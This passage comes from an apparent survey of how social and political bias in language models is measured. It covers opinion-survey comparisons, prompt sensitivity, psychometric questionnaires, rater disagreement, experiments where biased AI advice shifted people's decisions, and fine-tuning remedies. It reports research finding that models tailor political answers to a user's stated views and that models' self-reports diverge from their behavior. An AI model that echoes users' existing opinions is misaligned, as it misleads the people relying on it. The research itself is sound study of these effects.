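A model that always chose "not at all" would be 2.0 steps away and score only 0.33. The final score is the average over all questions.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative people and 0.774 with liberals, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. These were the groups the later model was closest to, but it was further than davinci from both liberals and very conservative people, and its score fell less with liberals. One reason the scores fell is that the later model typically gave a single answer more than 99 percent of the probability.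 In the example above, such a model can score at most 0.73, because no single answer matches a divided public.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries. The one Anthropic model they tested gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When it had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

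Their similarity measure ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country chose "a great deal", a model that always chose the next answer down would score no better than one that always chose "not at all". The two studies' scores therefore cannot be compared, even on similar questions.

### Current models

National averages hide differences within countries. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked each model every question 20 times in English, took its most common answer, and measured how far that was from each person's answer.

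Swedes' answers were closest to the models' on average and Bulgarians' were furthest away, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little under half a step per question on a five-point scale. Differences between social groups were smaller but consistent. Models were closer to people with more education and income, and further from religious people. Muslims were furthest from the models of any social group in the study, averaging 0.05 below Protestants. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain much of this distance, because most models either refuse those questions or answer in favor of equal rights.

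They also reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits. The differences between countries hardly shrank, so these traits alone don't explain Bulgaria's low score.

The scores are less useful for ranking models, because a model can score well by avoiding a position. The midpoint of a five-point scale is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, and the two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tend to answer there. Wightman and colleagues found that people's own tendency to give extreme answers could not explain the main gaps between groups.

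### Other languages and other countries

Durmus and colleagues found that even when they asked a model questions in Russian, its answers stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four newer models, with 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages and 13 countries. It compared four ways of putting each question. The table shows how much closer each one brought the models' answers to those of people in the country concerned, compared with the plain English question. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

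| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How would someone from [country] answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language barely helped, and it made the match slightly worse for three of the models. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role-play. But it reduced GPT-5.4's original gap of 0.343 by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because the models gave one answer to each question, which the researchers compared with a whole population's answers.

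The predictions improved most on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways. They were poor on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Models built for a particular language did no better than the leading general ones. When the Arabic model Jais was asked to predict how people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would answer, its answers moved further from theirs.

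### Order, wording and forced choice

All these results assume that a model has a fairly stable set of answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

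The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. They introduced the statements in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". For 23 of the 62 statements, whether GPT-3.5 agreed or disagreed depended on the introduction. The two most distant results for the same model were further apart than the quiz's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

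The quiz has no neutral option, and most earlier studies had instructed models to pick a side. When Röttger and colleagues dropped that instruction, several models gave no usable answer to any statement. In 95 of 100 unusable answers that the team read, the model said it could not express an opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a questionnaire that forces a choice records a preference where the model would otherwise have refused to answer.

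An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of countries with a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choice had therefore produced the ranking. GPT-4o may still treat nationalities unequally in a real decision, since the attitude tests found bias in models that gave unbiased answers to direct questions.

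### Who the model thinks is asking

People adjust their answers to the person who interviews them, and pollsters have studied these interviewer effects for decades. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) looked for the same effect in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the American parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the prompt presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

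The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left, partly because the models started on the left and had less room to move that way. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models also already assume a left-leaning asker. When asked what answer the person wanted to hear, with no information about that person, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time. They usually described the asker as a researcher or pollster, often because of the multiple-choice format. These descriptions may not reflect what drives the answers, but they are consistent with the finding that introducing the asker as an academic researcher changed almost nothing.

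A newspaper report that a model "leans left" is therefore accurate when the model answers survey questions without any information about the user, but it may be wrong when a conservative user has mentioned their politics. The greater risk for that user may be that the model's answers will match whatever they already think.

### Personality and value scales

Psychologists' questionnaires raise a deeper problem because they measure traits that a model may not have. A person who agrees with "I get chills when I hear sad music" is reporting an experience. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 such questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the differences between the models' scores. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and difficulty controlling emotions all correlated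 with that dimension at 0.93 or more in absolute value.

The dimension seems to reflect partly how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it gives socially approved answers. This interpretation is incomplete, because ratings of the questions' content explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how strongly each question was tied to the dimension. Still, it makes a low "empathy" score hard to interpret, since the model may simply have denied having an inner life.

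A questionnaire designed for models might avoid this problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about model behaviors such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers were highly consistent. Contreras then had 151 people rate the same models' replies to ordinary requests. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. For caution, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable, it was −0.14. With only 25 models, the correlation for each trait is imprecise, but the average is low enough to rule out a strong link.

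Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar result for values such as security and tradition. Two versions of a standard questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when the team compared either version with the probabilities the models assigned to prewritten replies that expressed those values in answer to real users' questions. The same questionnaire did predict which of these replies people identified with. Prewritten replies can't cover everything a model might say, but the test was much closer to ordinary use than a rating scale is.

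### Replies and better designs

*AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes in models, notes that psychologists long ago found that people tend to agree with any statement, so they wrote scales where agreeing with some statements indicates an attitude and agreeing with others indicates its opposite. This protects against the tendency to agree, but it doesn't ensure that self-reports match behavior. About half of Contreras's direct statements were worded in reverse, and the self-reports still did not predict what people saw.

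*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for comparing models, and cites evidence that different tests agree on the direction of a model's leaning. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this. They reworded the test for two models, and both stayed in its left-libertarian quarter throughout. So when the prompt gives no information about the user, the direction of a model's leaning is fairly dependable, but its exact position is not. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that when a scale designed for people fails on models, the format may be at fault. It cites work that scored values from models' free writing and largely recovered the structure that psychologists find in people.

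Several newer designs follow from these criticisms. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends letting a model reason before it answers, sampling dozens of answers, and using more than one measure. In one of his tests, a Mistral model that reasoned first was 0.188 away from American opinion when it always picked the most likely token and 0.022 away when it sampled. For comparison, the largest distance between any two countries he compared was 0.069.

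But the Mistral setup with the closest average match got the correlations between answers wrong. For example, someone who wants religion to have a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared the correlations across many runs of the model with those across survey respondents. The model's distance from Americans on this measure was 1.62, while human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. The comparison treats each run of a model as a separate person, which is debatable, but anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents makes the same assumption.

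Other researchers drop the multiple-choice format or combine it with open-ended answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both, because rating scales are easy to compare and open-ended answers are closer to normal use. IssueBench, by Röttger and colleagues, takes political issues and typical requests from real chat logs. According to *MillStone* (2025), it contains 2.49 million prompts for open-ended answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) builds on IssueBench and also varies the user's political stance, which Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest is essential. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) keeps the survey questions but averages over several wordings of each and compares whole distributions of answers.

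The best evidence for a claim such as "this model favors one party" now comes from testing the model on a large set of realistic requests, with varied wording and users. Questionnaires are still useful for finding topics to examine and for comparing versions of one model under identical conditions.

### When a model speaks for a group

Some companies and researchers ask models to answer survey questions in place of people, for example as a 70-year-old woman or a Muslim voter. A model can get a group's typical view wrong, or get it right but fail to reproduce the disagreement within the group.

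In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call these failures misportrayal and flattening. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and traced both failures to how models learn. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in what others write about blind people. A model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore answer as an outsider imagines a blind person would. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, so a model tends to repeat a group's most common answer and seldom gives its rarer ones.

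In an earlier study, Santurkar and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 percent, which resembles the majority view of Democrats but not the range of their views. In another, Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent and "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent. Among Russians in the survey, about 31 percent chose the first answer and 42 percent the second. The model exaggerated a conservative stereotype and gave almost no probability to the most common answer.

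Models can also make groups seem too similar. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' descriptions of different countries' values clustered near the middle of almost every scale. An average score can miss lost variation both within groups and between them, so an evaluator has to compare the spread of answers at both levels.

Flattening matters most when simulated answers replace real ones. A transport company that asks a model to play 500 disabled passengers may get the same opinion 500 times, and it may be the opinion of someone who isn't disabled. Questionnaires may be a poor way to check such simulations. Song and colleagues found that giving a model a demographic identity shifted its questionnaire answers in the direction seen in real people, but not its likely replies to users.

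### Asking people what is harmful

The alternative is to ask people, as developers routinely do when they pay annotators to label outputs as harmful or harmless. Ziems and colleagues point out that the annotators' managers and clients often decide which values take priority, so the annotators' own norms are not the only ones that count. Most projects then reduce the ratings of each output to one label, by majority vote or averaging.

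Suppose 100 people, 20 of them disabled, rate two chatbot replies. Reply A praises a wheelchair user as "inspirational" for going shopping. Reply B is a crude joke about politicians.

| Raters who call the reply harmful | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters (20) | 16 (80%) | 5 (25%) |
| Other raters (80) | 8 (10%) | 19 (24%) |
| **All raters (100)** | **24 (24%)** | **24 (24%)** |

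Both replies have the same average rating, and a majority vote labels both harmless. But four in five of the people reply A describes object to it, while disagreement about reply B is unrelated to disability. A model trained on the majority labels would learn that reply A is harmless. Small panels make this worse, because if a developer picks three raters at random from a large pool with the same make-up, about half of such panels (0.8³ = 51 percent) will have no disabled member.

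Two datasets let researchers measure such differences. DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, with far more ratings of each than usual. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. The dataset keeps every rating along with the rater's gender, age and ethnicity, so researchers can compare groups instead of treating disagreement as error.

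For PRISM (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who chose their own topics, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Each participant also filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model. Which models scored highest depended partly on who did the scoring, so a developer who recruits participants from one country may choose a different model than a developer who recruits from many. The participants were online workers who could use English, so the study left out many of the people whom current models serve worst.

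Group membership explains only part of how closely a person's values match a model's. In a newer study, Wightman and colleagues tried to predict this match for individual Europeans from their country and 15 social characteristics combined. These factors explained 43 percent of the variation for the model with the most predictable match and 28 percent for the model with the least. Most of the variation was therefore among people with similar recorded characteristics. The data concern values in general, not judgments of harm, but they are a reason not to treat one rater as representative of a group.

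Contreras's data bear on the common shortcut of replacing human raters with models. The average ratings by people and by a panel of three models correlated at 0.51 across the five traits, so the panel partly matched people's judgments. But the panel's ratings of wordiness followed word count much more closely (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44). The human raters all came from countries where English is the main first language, so the study can't show whose judgment the panel came closest to. Given the evidence on flattening, it would be risky to assume that such a panel preserves a minority's view.

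### Majority, groups or those affected

An evaluator with ratings like those in the table can use them in three ways. The first is to take the majority label, which is easy to compute and explain, gives every rater one vote, and prevents a few unusually sensitive or careless raters from deciding the outcome. It discards little information when groups agree, as they do on whether a reply explains how to make a weapon. But a group that makes up a fifth of the raters cannot win a vote alone, even if its members are unanimous and the text is about them.

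Reporting results by group keeps the information that the majority label discards. Anyone who saw 80 percent and 10 percent side by side would know that reply A needed a closer look. But the groups can be small. Dividing 123 raters evenly into ten groups leaves about 12 in each, and for a single conversation, a result of 50 percent from 12 people has a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way. Comparing groups over hundreds of conversations is far more reliable. The evaluator must also decide which groups to report, and a single row for "disabled people" hides the differences between a deaf rater and one with chronic pain. Even with results for each group, the evaluator still has to decide whether to block the reply.

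The third choice is to give more weight to the people whom an output affects. They bear the harm, and they may recognize insults that others miss. But the result then depends on the weight chosen. If disabled raters together count for half of the total, reply A scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 percent and still passes as harmless. It fails only if their share is above 57 percent, and nothing in the ratings shows whether 50 or 60 percent is right. It can also be unclear who is affected. A joke about a religion's treatment of women affects both believers and women, and women who are believers may disagree among themselves. Four of the 20 disabled raters saw no harm in reply A, and some of them might resent a system that removed it on their behalf.

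The choice should depend on what the evaluator needs to decide. A developer who must set a single rule for a filter needs some weighting, and a simple majority is itself a weighting that favors whichever group supplied the most raters. The developer should at least fix the weights before seeing the results and give reasons for them. Workshops with the affected groups are one way to arrive at those reasons. The case for reporting by group is stronger for published data. With individual ratings, such as those in DICES, other people can calculate a majority or apply their own weights, but they can't recover the 16 objections to reply A from a "harmless" label.

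## Experiments on people who use biased models

A biased output causes harm only once someone reads it, and often only once someone believes it or acts on it. Suppose a chatbot assigns Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop. The couple may simply swap, but if a manager follows the same kind of advice for fifty employees, women miss training that leads to promotion. Tests of the chatbot alone can't show whether people will follow its advice.

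*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, each adding more context. The capability layer covers what a system produces, such as whether it describes every nurse as a woman. The human interaction layer covers how the system affects the people who use it, such as whether a careers adviser who reads those descriptions stops suggesting nursing to boys. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and culture, such as whether fewer men become nurses once most advisers use the system. Attitude tests, hiring audits and opinion polls of models all belong to the capability layer.

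Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported that 85.6 percent of the evaluations their team had collected by October 2023 concerned capability, 9.1 percent human interaction and 5.3 percent systemic impact. Nobody seems to have repeated that count. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, and found that developers' own reporting on bias had declined. But their study did not cover effects on people and society. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still cites a 2023 source for the claim that researchers neglect human interaction and systemic impact.

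Capability scores are a poor substitute for evidence about how models affect people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that models with similar scores can behave differently and have different effects on their users. The most direct evidence of these effects comes from experiments that randomly assign some participants to use a biased system.

### Screening applicants with biased advice

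In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 adults in the United States to screen applicants for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), with all four matched for quality. The fifth clearly lacked the qualifications.

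Participants chose candidates without advice in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had set themselves. One set was neutral, one was moderately biased, and one recommended only white or only non-white candidates. The moderate bias either copied the average preferences of three real language models or reversed them.

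Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to favor one group by two to one. The table shows how often the advice and then the participants favored the white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: advice (%) | High-status jobs: people (%) | Low-status jobs: advice (%) | Low-status jobs: people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
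| Moderately pro-white | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Only white candidates | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Only non-white candidates | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious, but the table suggests they mostly accepted obvious bias too.

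The 90 percent figure is the share of cases in which both white candidates and one of the non-white candidates got an interview, not the share of interviews that went to white men. In the other 10 percent of cases, both non-white candidates and one white candidate got an interview. A white candidate therefore had about a 95 percent chance of an interview, and an equally qualified non-white candidate had about a 55 percent chance.

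The design probably made people rely on the advice more than they otherwise would. With four equally good candidates and little time, they lost nothing by following a recommendation. The system never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow plainly bad advice. The moderate bias was also far larger than the gaps of at most a few points that Gao and colleagues found in current models, most of which favored Black-named applicants. But people followed the advice whichever group it favored, so they would probably pass on a small bias in either direction too.

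In one survey, 80 percent of organizations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring it are not enough, because reviewers can't reliably recognize and correct a system's bias. The experiment it reports supports this for close decisions, where a reviewer has little other basis for choosing.

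### Talking with a slanted model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a biased model can change people's own political views, rather than their recommendations about strangers. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each talked with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, or with a neutral version. None of the participants knew that the model might be biased. The conversations were short, with participants sending an average of five messages.

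In one task, people gave their opinions on little-known topics before and after using the model to learn about them. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who had talked with the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with Democrats who had talked with the neutral one. On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative model raised those odds about fourfold in both parties.

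The liberal model had no additional effect on the second kind of topic, because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. Even a neutral chatbot can evidently change minds, perhaps by supplying information. Comparing a biased model with a neutral one therefore doesn't measure a chatbot's total influence. Measuring that would require a comparison group that didn't talk with a model.

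In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and revised it. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. All three versions of the model used similar persuasive techniques but emphasized different considerations, such as citizens' safety in the conservative version and equity in the liberal one.

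Fisher and colleagues show that people can absorb a model's slant even when it conflicts with their party's views. Their work does not establish how much a model's inherited slant matters, because a model instructed to argue for one side is much more partisan than an ordinary chatbot. An ordinary chatbot's slant may also change once a user reveals their politics, as Törnberg and Schimmel found.

### Suggestions while writing

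A writing assistant can influence the views of people who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

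Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, confirmed this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Similar suggestions had less influence when people read them as fixed text, so part of the effect seems to come from writing with the assistant. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and developing the ideas on the screen.

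The researchers in these experiments deliberately biased their assistants. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, instead used GPT-4o with a plain instruction to complete the user's text. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking for leave. The researchers randomly chose who got suggestions. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a festival.

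The researchers compared embeddings of whole texts. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. Suggestions also made texts more alike within each country. But they moved Indian writing toward American writing done without suggestions more than the reverse. Indians who had suggestions when describing the festival of Diwali tended to mention sweets and family gatherings, and left out the worship that others described.

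A classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Since 36 of the 65 people who received suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time, so the classifier could hardly tell the two groups' emails apart. Suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups, so corrected grammar doesn't explain the change.

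The evidence is less precise than the reported statistics suggest. The main test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they came from only 118 people, each of whom appears in many pairs. It is also unclear how much of the change is harmful. An Indian employee writing to an American manager may welcome a more American email, but describing one's own religion in an outsider's terms is a loss. Indian participants also gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, which is a quality-of-service harm.

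### People who absorb a system's bias

In these experiments, people had access to the biased system while they chose, talked or wrote. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used experiments with 1,401 people to test whether such a system's bias also affects the judgments they make on their own.

In the first experiment, 50 people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people called 53 percent sad. An image classifier trained on their answers called 65 percent sad. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and leaning toward "sad" was an easy way to predict them better.

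New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. After each judgment, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their initial judgments gradually became more biased. They called 49.9 percent of the groups sad before working with the classifier and 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for a photo of a financial manager, it produced a white man 85 percent of the time. One hundred participants repeatedly looked at photos of six people of different races and sexes and chose the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group saw abstract patterns. Afterwards, the first group chose white men 38.2 percent of the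 time, up from 32.4 percent, and the control group chose them 27.3 percent of the time, down from 28.4 percent.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations that an ordinary system's representational bias can change what people believe. The evidence is limited, though, because participants were guessing about strangers and had just seen dozens of images on the same theme. Algorithms can also improve people's judgment. In a task with moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

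### Warnings, labels and training

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the effect, which suggests that a notice on the screen may not be enough. Most participants had not noticed the bias or its influence on them.

Noticing a model's bias may not protect people from it. In the political experiment, 54 percent of those who talked with a slanted model recognized the slant, but it seemed to influence them as much as the others. People who said they knew more about AI than most shifted somewhat less in a few of the comparisons. These results are only suggestive, because the groups were small and neither noticing the slant nor knowing about AI was randomly assigned.

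Wilson and colleagues tested an intervention closer to workplace bias training. Half the participants took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before screening applicants, and half took it afterwards. Taking the test first seemed to increase selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by about 13 percent, but no individual comparison was statistically reliable. Test scores did not help predict participants' choices. Participants who called the system's recommendations poor still followed some of them. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favor white candidates than they were without advice.

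Source labels have had mixed effects. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants trusted a supposedly American model more, in some respects, than a supposedly Chinese one, but the two models changed their attitudes equally. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) showed Spanish speakers gender-biased statements drawn from Google's autocomplete, mixed with unbiased facts written by people. Telling participants that some of the material came from AI did not affect how much they agreed with it. The researchers suggest that people may examine AI text less carefully than human text, but their result shows only that the label did not make people more careful.

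Labeling a system as AI can even increase its influence. When the face classifier disagreed with participants, they changed their answer 33 percent of the time if they knew it was an AI, but only 17 percent if they thought it was a person. Answers from real people changed participants' minds 11 percent of the time, but 32 percent when the researchers presented them as an AI's. People who believe a machine is good at a task have a reason to follow it, so a notice that reads only "made with AI" may make them more likely to accept its answers.

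### From a trial to a society

These experiments randomly assigned people to use a biased system, so they provide good evidence that the bias caused the change. They provide much less evidence about how long the change lasts. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias they produced persists. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), an AI coach gave people biased or inclusive prompts about disability. Their judgments shifted immediately, but the study could not test whether the shifts lasted. Deeper attitudes may be hard to change for long. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which examples that contradict a stereotype weakened implicit bias only briefly.

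Months of daily use could have a larger effect than a single session, or a smaller one if users learn where a system goes wrong. Following the same people over time would show which. Participants in these studies also had little at stake. A recruiter who will work with the person they hire might read résumés more carefully, but a recruiter with two hundred résumés to read might rely on the advice even more.

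An experiment on individual recruiters cannot detect effects that appear only when many people use the same system. Suppose ten employers each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject that applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten follow one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 20 percent. The average employer is no more biased in the second case, but qualified applicants are far more likely to be rejected by all ten.

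A model's bias may affect a society less than it affects individual users in an experiment. People also listen to friends, read newspapers and use competing models, and one person's shift to the left may offset another's to the right. Researchers therefore can't soundly estimate harm to a society by multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users.

Researchers have measured such effects for older media. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. The two economists could compare towns because some cable companies added the channel earlier than others. If a company introduced a screening tool in some branches before others, researchers could similarly compare who gets interviews, jobs and promotions.

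There is still little field evidence on language models. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) studies how much control people think they have when they use generative AI in recruiting, rather than whom they hire. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in daily conversation. People used that phrase long before chatbots, so to show that the software caused the increase, researchers would need recordings from before and after it became common, and a comparison with people who rarely use it.

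Real hiring is also difficult to study because outside researchers usually have neither employers' records of whom they hired nor developers' records of what their models recommended. A study would need both, along with the decisions recruiters made before they saw the model's advice.

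## Trials of remedies after pretraining

Warning people about a biased writing assistant did not protect them from its influence, so developers have good reason to fix the model itself. They could change the pretraining data, but few organizations can afford to pretrain a model again. Many more can fine-tune an existing model on a small set of examples or add instructions to its prompt. Psychologists have studied how to reduce human prejudice since at least the 1950s, and several teams have adapted methods from that research into examples and prompts for language models.

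### Contact between groups

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share common goals and cooperate, and when authorities support the contact. Later researchers extended this idea to online contact and to indirect contact, such as knowing someone who has friends in the other group.

Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) based prompts on this theory in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*. One prompt asks whether the user should collaborate with deaf students on a project. In a second version, the user first mentions having been in class with deaf students and admiring their dedication. In a third, the user mentions having found them distracting. The team combined nearly 600 descriptions of people with five settings, such as schools and hospitals, and with both friendly and hostile actions. They counted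 an answer as biased if it declined a friendly action or endorsed a hostile one.

The chat version of Llama 2 gave biased answers to 27 percent of yes-or-no questions asked without a story, 19 percent of those asked after a story about a good experience, and 38 percent of those asked after a story about a bad one. After the model was fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts with unbiased answers, its biased answers to other prompts without a story, in a mix of question formats, fell from 41.6 to 2.4 percent.

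Simulated contact probably did not cause this improvement. The training examples supplied the right answer, which was the same whether the story described a good experience, a bad one or none. The model could therefore succeed by accepting every friendly action and rejecting every hostile one, regardless of the story. This simpler explanation also fits the finding that, after training only on prompts about equal status, common goals and cooperation, the model gave almost no biased answers even on prompts about support from authorities.

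The improvement carried over only partly to other formats. After training on yes-or-no questions, the share of biased answers to questions with the options "mostly" and "rarely" fell from 47 to 18 percent when the questions came without a story, but stayed at about 50 percent when they came with one. A model that answers "mostly" to everything scores 50 percent, because half the actions are friendly and half are hostile. Scores near 50 percent may therefore reflect a model giving the same answer every time more than prejudice.

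The team also used BBQ questions whose passage does not contain the answer. Accuracy rose from 36 percent to between 39 and 44 percent, depending on the training set. Guessing among the three options would give 33 percent. On questions about disability, accuracy fell slightly with all eight training sets.

### Warmth and competence

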